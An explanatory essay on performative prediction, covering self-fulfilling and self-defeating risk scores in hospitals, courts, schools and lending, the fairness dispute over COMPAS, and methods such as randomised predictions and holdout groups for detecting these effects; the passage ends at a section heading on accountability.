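A newspaper that causes a bank run by forecasting one can count the forecast as correct. Institutions usually compare predictions with outcomes and look for mistakes when the two don't match. A self-fulfilling prediction may match the outcome it caused, so nobody looks for a mistake. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens call the result "errors without error signals".

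In one thought experiment, police captains receive daily crime forecasts for a month, unaware that a software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hot spots. Her officers record more crime there, so the forecasts appear to work. Another captain keeps patrols at their usual level and only changes which officers cover the hot spots. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere, which gives her a reason to question the software. A third sends officers away from the hot spots to spare them stress, and her records don't show the predicted crime. The forecasts are worthless in every precinct, but the first captain's records don't reveal this because her extra patrols made them match the forecasts.

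Similarly, doctors who withdraw life support from every coma patient with a bad test result may become more confident in a test that nobody has checked.

These are yes-or-no predictions. A model that gives probabilities can leave more evidence of its effect, because outcomes may move further than it predicted. Whether an institution notices this depends on how it measures accuracy.

### A model that costs lives and ranks patients better

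In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital uses past records to build a model that predicts survival, then treats only patients with better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours get worse forecasts because they die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops giving radiotherapy to the patients who benefit most from it.

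Suppose half of a group of patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. In this invented example, two-year survival is 40% with treatment and 10% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% with treatment and 50% without it for slow-growing ones. The ranking score (AUC) is here the chance that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This is the same measure on which Virginia's sentencing tool scored about 58%.

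| Situation | Fast-growing: survival | Slow-growing: survival | All patients: survival | Ranking score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Doctors treat only slow-growing tumours | 10% | 60% | 35% | 77% | 0.21 |
| The same, after retraining | 10% | 60% | 35% | 77% | 0.165 |
| Doctors treat only fast-growing tumours (original model) | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 0.25 |

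Once doctors follow the model, 30 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within two years. Yet the model appears more accurate, as its ranking score rises and its squared error falls. If the hospital had given the same number of treatments to the patients with fast-growing tumours instead, more patients would have survived, but both accuracy measures would have been worse than before, so a hospital that chose between these two policies by accuracy would choose the one with more deaths.

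Calibration reveals a problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 10% survive. But the hospital may conclude that the model is out of date and retrain it. The new model correctly predicts 10% survival for this group and 60% for the other, and doctors continue to withhold treatment from the first group. As with any stable model, good calibration now doesn't show how many deaths the model's use causes.

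Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, in which the treatment, the outcome and the one fact the model uses about each patient can each take only two values. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so a better ranking score means that the gap between the groups' outcomes has widened. The model did harm if the group with the worse outlook changed treatment, because its outcomes must have become worse, and it helped if the group with the better outlook did. In the paper's simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the ranking score by more than 10 points, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

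They call a model self-fulfilling if its ranking score doesn't fall after deployment. This statistical criterion is looser than the causal one that King and Mertens use.

Their other main result is about a model that is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated, without retraining, once doctors use it. In their setting, such a model hasn't changed survival rates, because its forecasts match both the old rates and the new ones. So for each group, either the treatment didn't change or it has no effect on survival.

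This conclusion depends on each forecast covering only one kind of patient. Real models use many facts, and patients with the same forecast may respond differently to treatment. If a change in treatment prevented ten deaths and caused ten others among patients with the same forecast, the model would stay calibrated. Continued calibration shows that average outcomes at each forecast haven't changed, but individual patients may still have done better or worse.

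### A warning that works can look like a false alarm

Suppose a school's model gives each of 100 pupils a 40% chance of graduating. The school tutors them, and 70 graduate. The warnings have helped about 30 pupils, but the forecast looks 30 percentage points too pessimistic. Someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes cannot tell whether the tutoring worked or the model was wrong all along.

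King and Mertens consider the visible errors of self-defeating predictions useful because they prompt people to look for mistakes. But the obvious corrections would do harm here. The school might abandon the warnings as inaccurate, or retrain the model and then stop tutoring similar pupils. Van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise warn that a hospital might withdraw a beneficial model because its accuracy had fallen.

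### Missing outcomes and misleading records

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. Suppose a tool estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 60% chance of offending before trial. A judge jails 90 of them and releases the ten with steady jobs and supportive families. Three of the ten offend. That rate is half what the tool predicted, but it can't show whether the tool was wrong about the whole group, because the judge released the people who looked safest and nobody knows what the other 90 would have done if released. If the developer records those 90 as not offending, the apparent rate for all 100 falls to 3%.

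Comparing harsh and lenient judges helps somewhat, but it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail. Lenders have the same problem with applicants whom every lender refuses.

A complete set of outcomes can also mislead. In *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, Genin and Zezulka discuss a well-known case from research on pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, published by Gregory Cooper and colleagues in 1997. A model trained to predict deaths learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the records because doctors often admitted asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive.

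Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients would have received the same care. If doctors had sent patients home because of low scores, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that made their scores low. Genin and Zezulka classify this as a self-defeating prediction, because acting on the forecast of survival would have led to deaths. The errors would eventually have become visible, but only through those deaths.

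Their example of unemployment scores works in the opposite direction. Suppose an employment service has usually put some people in ineffective training programmes, so they stay unemployed for longer. A model trained on its records will correctly rate similar people as high-risk. Under an Austrian scheme that Genin and Zezulka describe, people with the worst prospects get only limited support, which could make the prediction come true. In Belgium, high-risk people get priority, which could make the prediction self-defeating. The model would be equally accurate in a test on past records whichever policy the service then adopted.

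### Recording predictions and varying them

To measure how predictions affect outcomes, researchers need a record of what the model predicted for each person, which datasets seldom include, and of what people did in response. Without the predictions, a developer can easily misjudge a replacement model. For example, if each point added to the predicted risk raises the default rate by half a point, and the new model's predictions are 20 points lower, defaults will be 10 points lower than the old data suggest.

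The most direct test is to assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this while collecting training data, before anyone builds or deploys a model. A coin toss determines whether each case receives a prediction of yes or no. If the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have affected the outcomes.

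If the outcome occurs at rate a in one group and b in the other, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × (a + b)(2 − a − b) / [2(a − b)²]

cases, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. Distinguishing 30% from 40% takes about 175 cases per group. At this size the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so a study would miss a real effect about half the time. Having an 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many cases.

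Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions affect everyone similarly. If helpful and harmful effects cancel out, the test will miss them. Random predictions may also have weaker effects than real ones, because a teacher or judge who knows that some predictions are random has less reason to act on them.

When a model influences the data used to estimate it, developers also need to calculate the uncertainty differently. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals and significance tests for this situation.

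A less drastic method is to add a little random variation to real predictions. This shows what small changes in a score do, but not what would happen if a score of 20% became 80%. If a prediction affects the outcome only through a decision, researchers can randomise the decision instead. In principle, a lender could randomly vary interest rates among similar applicants. However, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) notes that regulation prevents lenders from doing this.

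Institutions can also keep a *holdout group*, for which nobody sees any predictions. They can then compare showing a prediction with showing none, which was one of the two comparisons that mattered for Eric Loomis's sentence.

Withholding predictions from whole schools or clinics is often better than withholding them from individuals. If a counsellor has time to help only ten pupils, a warning about one pupil may take help away from another. The pupils with warnings would then do better than the rest even if the total number of graduates stayed the same. Comparing schools that get warnings with schools that don't would avoid mistaking this shift in help for an overall benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design for medicine, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers can see the model's predictions and others can't.

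Comparing people just above and below a cutoff, as researchers did with Virginia's sentencing tool, requires no deliberate randomisation. But the result applies only to people near the cutoff, and if the cutoff separates two labels, the comparison measures the effect of the label, not the effect of the whole system.

### Treating the prediction as an input

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang examine a method that uses existing records. Researchers train a second model to predict each person's outcome from the facts about them and the prediction they received. They then change the prediction while keeping the facts the same, and see how the expected outcome changes.

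Past records can't show how much a prediction affected the outcome if the original model always gives the same prediction to people with the same facts. Suppose a lender's risk score p always equals an applicant's debt ratio x, and the default rate is 0.3x + 0.5p. Since p equals x in every record, the data fit 0.8x, where the score has no effect, as well as 0.8p, where it has the entire effect. More records of the same kind won't reveal the true formula. In a simulation based on census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a second model trained on such records attributed the outcome entirely to the original model's prediction. When they changed the original model, the second model's forecasts were worse than those of a model that ignored predictions altogether.

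Random variation in the predictions solves this problem. The method can also work without random variation if the original model is more complex than the real relationship between the facts and the outcome. If the lender's score is the square of a borrower's debt, and debt alone would raise defaults in a straight line, any curve in the default rate must come from the score. But the researchers have to know that the underlying relationship is straight, because if it is curved, they will credit the score with an effect it doesn't have.

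Researchers can also detect these effects when predictions come as labels, such as "high risk". A jump in outcomes at the point where the label changes is evidence that the label has an effect, provided that everything else varies smoothly. To apply the result to people far from that point, researchers must assume that the label has the same effect on everyone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using the method for small changes to a model rather than large ones. The method also assumes that predictions don't alter the recorded facts about people and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome.

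### The dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System provided an unusually large test of these methods. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools an estimate of each public middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The models used more than 40 facts, including attendance, test scores, race and family income, and the state retrained them every year. The system labeled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and the state advised schools to help the high-risk pupils first.

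Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed the scores and graduation records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system ranked pupils fairly well, with a ranking score of 80%. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

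However, the scores consistently understated the chance of graduating. About 80% of White pupils with scores around 0.35 graduated, and so did about 80% of non-White pupils with scores around 0.6. Schools that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

Successful warnings would also make the scores look too pessimistic, but probably not by this much. Pupils with a score of 0.35 graduate 80% of the time, so the score is 45 percentage points too low. The study's estimates of the warnings' effect are far smaller.

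Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect by comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. The system put a margin of error around each score, usually 0.03 either way, and labelled a pupil high-risk if the top of that range was below 0.785. The comparison covered pupils whose top value was within 0.01 of this cutoff, in school districts that logged in at least once a year. Pupils on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores around the cutoff.

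| Change in label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. The estimate for the high-risk label rose to 5.7 points when the researchers halved the range of scores they compared, and fell to 2.4 when they doubled it. Estimates for girls, non-White pupils and pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches ranged from about zero to 2.8 points. None of these estimates was statistically significant.

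Even a real gain for pupils labelled high-risk might overstate the benefit to the state. If schools had limited help to give, part of the difference could have come from helping moderate-risk pupils less.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried treating the prediction as an input. They trained one model on the facts about pupils and another on the same facts plus the state's scores and labels. Both models had an average squared error of 0.052, so adding the predictions made no visible difference. The researchers had hoped that yearly retraining would give similar pupils different scores in different years, but they acknowledge that this variation may not have been random enough.

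The test also had little chance of finding an effect of this size. Suppose the high-risk label raised graduation by 5 percentage points for 11% of pupils and was unrelated to every other fact about them. Including the label would lower the squared error by 0.05² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.0002, which wouldn't show in a result rounded to three decimal places. In reality the other facts largely determine the label, so the improvement would be even smaller. The null result therefore adds little evidence beyond the cutoff comparison.

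It's also unclear what schools did in response to the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no specific instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record the help that followed. If the warnings had no effect, that may be because schools offered no extra help or because the help didn't work.

Randomised trials of other warning systems found little benefit, according to Perdomo and colleagues. In a 2014 trial of 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, roughly half the schools adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether the warnings would affect graduation.

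Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the group picked by a model that also used facts about individual pupils. If help raised graduation by 5 percentage points in either group, the statewide rate would rise by the same 0.55 points. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level prediction was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes", since a state can give schools smaller classes or better facilities.

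That argument assumes that help works equally well in both groups, which the study could not test. A school-level model would also overlook struggling pupils in successful schools. But the argument shows that evidence that warnings help pupils wouldn't be enough to justify individual scores, because the state could have given the same help without scoring each pupil.

### A separate forecast for each decision

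Doctors in the tumour example would probably have acted differently if they had seen each patient's forecast survival both with and without treatment. For fast-growing tumours, survival was 40% with treatment and 10% without it. For slow-growing tumours, it was 60% with treatment and 50% without it. The original model provided only the forecasts with treatment, so doctors couldn't tell from it who benefited most.

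Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want courts to have similar information, with one forecast of reoffending if the defendant goes to prison and another if the defendant gets probation or community service. They know of no existing tool that provides this. The developers of COMPAS drew heavily on an earlier reconviction score by John Copas and Peter Marshall, who acknowledged that their method did not account for the offender's sentence.

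Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that courts have, by chance, imprisoned people with blue hair especially often. Prison makes people more likely to reoffend, so blue hair predicts reoffending even though it has no other connection with crime. If researchers compare only people who received the same sentence, the association disappears. Membership in a violent white supremacist group would still predict reoffending in that comparison, because members might return to the group after any sentence.

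This comparison works only if nothing else distorts it. For example, suppose there are 100 defendants with blue hair and 100 without. Half of each group are dangerous in a way that judges notice but the records don't show. Judges imprison everyone with blue hair, and only the dangerous people among the rest. On probation, 60% of dangerous people and 20% of those who aren't dangerous would reoffend. Prison adds 10 percentage points to both rates.

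Overall, 50% of people with blue hair reoffend, compared with 45% of other people. Among prisoners, the rates are 50% for people with blue hair and 70% for the others. The other prisoners are all dangerous, but only half of the prisoners with blue hair are, so comparing people with the same sentence replaces a small misleading association with a larger one in the opposite direction.

The tool would underestimate how often people with blue hair reoffend on probation. None of them received probation, so the tool would have to base its forecast on other people who did, 20% of whom reoffended. The correct figure for people with blue hair is 40%. The tool would therefore make prison appear to raise their risk from 20% to 50%, when prison actually raises it from 40% to 50%.

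Conditioning on imprisonment therefore works only if the records include everything that influenced both the sentence and later offending, and if similar people received different sentences. Researchers must also account for sentence length, since one year and five years in prison may have different effects. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen admit that their method is crude and that separating the causes in practice may be extremely difficult.

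A difference between the two forecasts shows only that the sentence affects reoffending. Performative effects also require the score to affect the sentence, so the paper goes too far when it suggests that the difference points to them.

### What courts and hospitals can test

A court could not ethically give a defendant a false high score to find out whether prison causes further crime. A more acceptable experiment would randomly choose the cases in which judges see the real score. Nobody would receive false information, though some defendants might lose the benefit of a low score. Such a trial would show the effect of providing scores, but it would have to be very large to detect a small effect.

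Hospitals have more experience with randomised trials, which are easiest to justify when doctors don't know which treatment is better or cannot treat everyone. The hospital in the tumour example had already decided to treat fewer patients, so it could have chosen at random who would go without radiotherapy and compared the results for each type of tumour. For fast-growing tumours, where the survival rates were 40% and 10%, about 40 patients in each group would probably have been enough to find the effect. Finding the smaller effect for slow-growing tumours, where the rates were 60% and 50%, would have taken nearly 400 in each.

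About 12 of the 40 untreated patients with fast-growing tumours would have died within two years, although treatment would have saved them. That is a serious harm, but introducing the model without a trial would have caused as many deaths among every 40 such patients for as long as the hospital used it. Doctors could reduce the harm by checking results early and stopping the trial if the difference in survival was large.

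If a trial is impossible, a hospital can compare outcomes before and after introducing a model, as long as it tracks deaths and treatments as well as accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes in care during the same period can distort this comparison. A hospital may also be unable to build separate forecasts from old records. If it has treated everyone, it has no data on what happens to untreated patients.

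Time is another constraint. Wisconsin had to wait at least four years to learn whether an eighth-grader graduated on time, and by then it had replaced the model several times. King and Mertens point out that in emergencies, people may need to act on a prediction before anyone can run a controlled study. For the coma test, waiting doesn't help if doctors always withdraw life support after a bad result. To find out how often the test is wrong, doctors would have to keep some of those patients alive, possibly against the wishes of families who believe the prognosis.

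## What does performativity add to the usual accounts of algorithmic bias?

Critics of predictive software usually object that it is biased. On the standard account, developers train a model on records that reflect past discrimination, or they design it badly, for instance by having it predict arrests when they care about crime. The model then makes more mistakes, or more damaging ones, about one group than about another. The proposed remedies are better data, a better design, or a requirement that the model meet some statistical standard of fairness.

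Narayanan, a critic of this account, lists several of its successes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026). Amazon scrapped a gender-biased tool for screening job applicants, and British police changed a risk tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He doubts that either would have happened without public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

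### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known use of this account is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation that compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race.

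According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data mistakenly included too many people who had reoffended, so its two-year reoffending rate was 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake hardly affected the error rates, because ProPublica calculated each one only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not.

Both sides could be right, because their standards generally conflict when groups have different *base rates*, or shares of people who reoffend. Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 20%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. In one group of 100 people, 75 get the high score and 45 of them reoffend, as do 5 of the other 25. In another group of 100, only 25 get the high score and 15 of them reoffend, as do 15 of the other 75. Among people who didn't reoffend, 30 of 50 in the first group got the high score, or 60%, but only 10 of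 70 in the second, or 14%. To equalise those rates, the developer would have to let the same score mean different things in different groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, pointed out this conflict. It disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

This argument takes the base rates as given. If predictions affect behaviour, earlier predictions may have helped to produce them.

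### When predictions help produce the base rates

Suppose two groups would both reoffend at a rate of 20% without predictions, but officials respond to their scores differently. They send people in the first group to prison, which in this example makes reoffending more likely, and give the second group support that keeps its rate at 20%. As in the probation example, retraining can then settle at a score of 40% for the first group and 20% for the second. Both scores match the actual rates, so an auditor who checks calibration will find nothing wrong.

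An auditor who compares error rates will find a large difference between the groups. If officials count any score above 30% as high, they label everyone in the first group high-risk, including the 60% who don't reoffend, and nobody in the second. The developer can reply that the error rates must differ because the base rates do. That is mathematically correct, but it leaves out that the whole difference in base rates comes from how officials responded to the scores. If they gave the first group the same support as the second, the base rates would be equal again and the two standards would no longer conflict. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reports that Somerstep and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effects of decisions can remove such conflicts.

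A false belief about a group can pass the same audit. Suppose the developer's prejudice leads them to predict that 40% of the first group will reoffend, when the true rate is 20%. If officials act on that prediction and this raises the rate to 40%, the prediction will look accurate when tested on later records. A test on records from before the score was used would have caught the mistake.

The example assumes that prison increases reoffending, but the evidence on this is mixed. ProPublica's figures also can't show how much, if any, of the difference in reoffending between Black and white defendants in Florida came from earlier scores.

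Accurate predictions can do harm even when only one group is involved, as the calibrated radiotherapy model described by van Amsterdam and colleagues did. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin give another example, based on the pneumonia patients with asthma who survived because doctors sent them to intensive care. If a forecaster wanted to be right after doctors had reacted, a low-risk forecast would fail because doctors would send these patients home and more of them would die, while a high-risk forecast would fail because intensive care would save them. A medium-risk forecast might lead to an intermediate level of care and so come true, but the patients would be worse off than if the forecaster had wrongly predicted a high risk.

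After deployment, an auditor can also mistake a benefit for unfairness. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, imagine a model that predicts from income which loan applicants will become homeowners. At training, its predictions are equally reliable for two groups, one of them poorer. Lenders then raise their approval rate from 30% to 90% for applicants in the poorer group who the model predicts will not become homeowners. On the paper's assumptions, the share of these applicants who do become homeowners rises from 45% to 76%. The model's negative prediction is now right for only 24% of them, compared with 55% in the other group. By a standard measure the model has become unfair, but only because more people in the poorer group own homes. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend testing such predictions against what would have happened under a fixed decision, such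 as refusing the loan.

### Fair lending rules that can lower credit scores

If decisions change people, a rule that makes predictions or decisions look fair today may hurt the group it is meant to protect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. The paper compares three lending policies. The first simply maximises profit. The other two also maximise profit, but one requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group (*demographic parity*), and the other requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay (*equal opportunity*).

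An invented example shows how such a rule can go wrong. Suppose repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if the chance is above 80%. Of 100 applicants in the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance.

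| Share of the group that gets loans | Lowest chance of repaying among borrowers | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit) | 90% | +7 |
| 50% | 70% | +8.5 |
| 90% | 50% | −1.5 |

If the other group is much larger, demographic parity will pull the lending rate for the disadvantaged group close to the larger group's rate. If that rate is 50%, the rule helps, because the bank lends to people it had been too cautious to serve. If it is 90%, the bank lends to many people who will default, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls.

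Liu and colleagues proved that either fairness rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average, provided that the ratio of what it loses from a default to what it gains from repayment is higher than the borrower's. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if the profit-maximising bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other, so that equalising the shares means rejecting some of the disadvantaged applicants it would have accepted.

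These results don't show that fairness rules usually do harm. The rules help in more cases when a bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group can repay, because it then lends that group too little. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct policy, in which the bank approves the share of the group's applicants that most improves the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. This policy requires a good estimate of how loans affect scores, which the paper assumes instead of measuring. The paper also assumes that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score on average, and it covers only one round of lending.

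Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer policy can also benefit the lender. In one version, fairness means reducing the burden on whichever group is worse off. Putting enough weight on fairness then lowers the lender's later losses if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point become less costly to the lender after getting a loan than after being refused. However, when the lender's loss counts only classification errors, it can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy, since people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify. This is steering, and the lender's gain doesn't show whether borrowers are better off.

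### Judging predictions by what happens to people

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, argue that fairness should concern the distribution of social goods after deployment, not the distribution of predictions during training. This *prospective fairness*, as they call it, requires forecasting how a proposed policy, including the scores and what officials will do with them, would change an inequality that matters.

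Zezulka and Genin tried this on Swiss records of people who became unemployed in 2003. Women were more likely than men to remain unemployed for a year. The simulated policy assigned people to training programmes in order of risk score, highest first, and put each person on the most effective programme that still had room. Zezulka and Genin compared ordinary scores with scores adjusted towards equal opportunity.

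| Policy | Women unemployed long-term | Men unemployed long-term | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal-opportunity scores | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The adjustment brought women's scores closer to men's and so understated women's risk, which meant fewer women got places on the effective programmes. With unadjusted scores, women's higher risk brought them more help, and the gap narrowed. If the employment service had withheld training from everyone with a high score, the same adjustment might have protected women. Whether an adjusted score is fairer therefore depends on how officials use it.

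At the actual number of places, the adjustment left women only half a percentage point worse off. Adding places made a far larger difference under either kind of score. The simulation assumes that programmes would work equally well after a fivefold expansion, and that the records contain everything that influenced both who got training and who found work. It also leaves out feedback, in which one spell of unemployment changes the facts used to score the next. It illustrates well how a fairness rule can backfire, but it does not measure the actual effect of such a rule on Swiss workers.

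Narayanan objects to the usual account more broadly. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so calling an algorithm fair or unfair is in effect a category error. In his view, fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision, including the officials, the rules and the help on offer. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he suggests, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to using scores that defendants can't understand or challenge.

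Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, reaches a similar position in his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that his doubts began with a project in Memphis. His team built a model to predict which properties needed investment, but it failed because the city didn't have the money to repair or demolish them. Green wants data scientists to judge an algorithm by its effects in the world, because a tool can score well on accuracy and fairness and still fail when its users misunderstand it or don't want its information.

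Both arguments would hold even if no prediction ever affected its own outcome. Performativity strengthens them by explaining how measured accuracy can improve while people's lives get worse. But effects are much harder to establish than error rates. A developer can compare error rates as soon as the outcomes are in, whereas Wisconsin used its dropout warnings for over a decade and researchers still couldn't say whether the warnings helped. In an earlier textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors treated fairness measures as diagnostics that may point to a problem, but that developers shouldn't build in as constraints. That seems better than discarding the measures.

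### Is performativity a new name for an old problem?

Engineers call it *distribution shift* when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner agree that performativity usually appears in practice as distribution shift. But recessions and epidemics also cause shifts, whereas performative prediction concerns only those caused by deploying the model. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Retraining gives the bank a better model if a recession has raised defaults, but if the bank's own interest rates have raised them, retraining fits the next model to defaults the bank caused. Once retraining has settled, the data stop changing, so in the example of the two groups, engineers watching for a shift would see none while 40% of the first group went on reoffending.

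*Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, also covers only part of the subject. It applies when borrowers learn to raise their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay, a performative effect that makes the scores less accurate. It doesn't cover self-fulfilling scores, which become more accurate.

Performativity overlaps more with *disparate impact*. Under this American legal doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that. Lawyers who use the doctrine already look at effects, so they don't need a new term for the harm to a group when officials send its members to prison. Performativity matters more when they assess the justification. An employer or lender may defend a practice by showing that it predicts well, but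 that defence should count for less if the practice helped to cause the outcomes it predicts. This is an argument about how much weight the evidence deserves, not a description of how courts have ruled.

Performativity is therefore not just a new name for distribution shift or Goodhart's law, though it is partly a new name for disparate impact. Its central idea is old, since Merton described false beliefs about a group becoming true in 1948. The newer contribution is a way to work out when a model's predictions will make themselves true, and to ask how much of a base rate the model's own use has produced.

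### Human judgement and useful predictions

Human judgement is performative too. A judge who imprisons someone on a hunch can cause the same later crime as a judge who relies on a score, and a court that stopped using COMPAS would still have judges making predictions. Showing that a score has harmful effects therefore isn't enough to justify removing it. The court should compare those effects with the effects of the judgements that would replace the score, which might do more harm.

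Still, one tool can repeat the same mistake in every courtroom, while judges make different mistakes, some of which offset each other. Because judges decide differently, researchers can also compare what happens to similar defendants, and they would lose that evidence if every judge followed the same score. But Narayanan points out that bias is easier to measure in one centralised system than in thousands of scattered human decisions.

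Almost every useful prediction about people is performative. A hospital predicts which patients are likely to die because it hopes to prevent some of the deaths, and Green's model in Memphis would have been worth building only if it had changed what the city did. Calling a prediction performative is therefore not a criticism. Zezulka and Genin accept this, and observe that people usually want high-risk predictions to be self-defeating and low-risk predictions to be self-fulfilling.

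On one account, the harm comes from ambiguous predictions. "This patient is high risk" could mean that the patient is in danger unless doctors intervene, or that the patient is in danger whatever they do. An official who takes it the second way may give up on someone whom treatment or training would have helped. The proposed remedy is to make a separate forecast for each available decision. This would remove much of the danger in hospitals and employment offices, but it would help less with recommendation systems, which use predictions to decide what to display without an official who could misread them.

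### How much of the harm does each account explain?

Ordinary bias arguably explains most of the documented harm. ProPublica could count the people whom COMPAS had wrongly rated as risky, but nobody can show that a score caused a particular defendant to commit the crime it predicted. The best evidence from Virginia suggests that high scores near the cutoff slightly reduced later charges.

There are two reasons to expect that the record understates the harm done by self-fulfilling predictions. The first is that few people may have looked for it. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, complain that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid considerable attention to bias and little to performative prediction. The second is that such harm is harder to see, because the prediction turns out to be right. Neither reason is evidence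 of how much harm there is.

Narayanan disputes the premise for a different reason. He finds it surprisingly hard to name many algorithmic injustices that people have both understood and adequately remedied as discrimination. But most of his examples aren't performative. One hiring tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. The harm there is that employers reject people for reasons unrelated to the job. In the Netherlands, a scandal over an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud brought down the government. A false accusation of this kind can ruin someone, but it doesn't cause them to commit fraud. Narayanan blames such cases on flawed data and the lack of any chance to appeal.

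The objection therefore still holds as a claim about priorities. An institution should first check whether its model works at all and whether its mistakes fall mainly on one group, since those failures are common and comparatively easy to find. It should look separately for performative effects where officials act forcefully on a score and the people affected cannot show what they would otherwise have done, as with a prison sentence, a refused loan or the withdrawal of treatment.

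## Who is accountable when a prediction helps cause its outcome?

When a refused loan or a long prison sentence helps cause the outcome that a score predicted, someone should be able to justify that outcome. King and Mertens argue that often nobody can, even when everyone involved is honest and competent.

### "I only predicted it"

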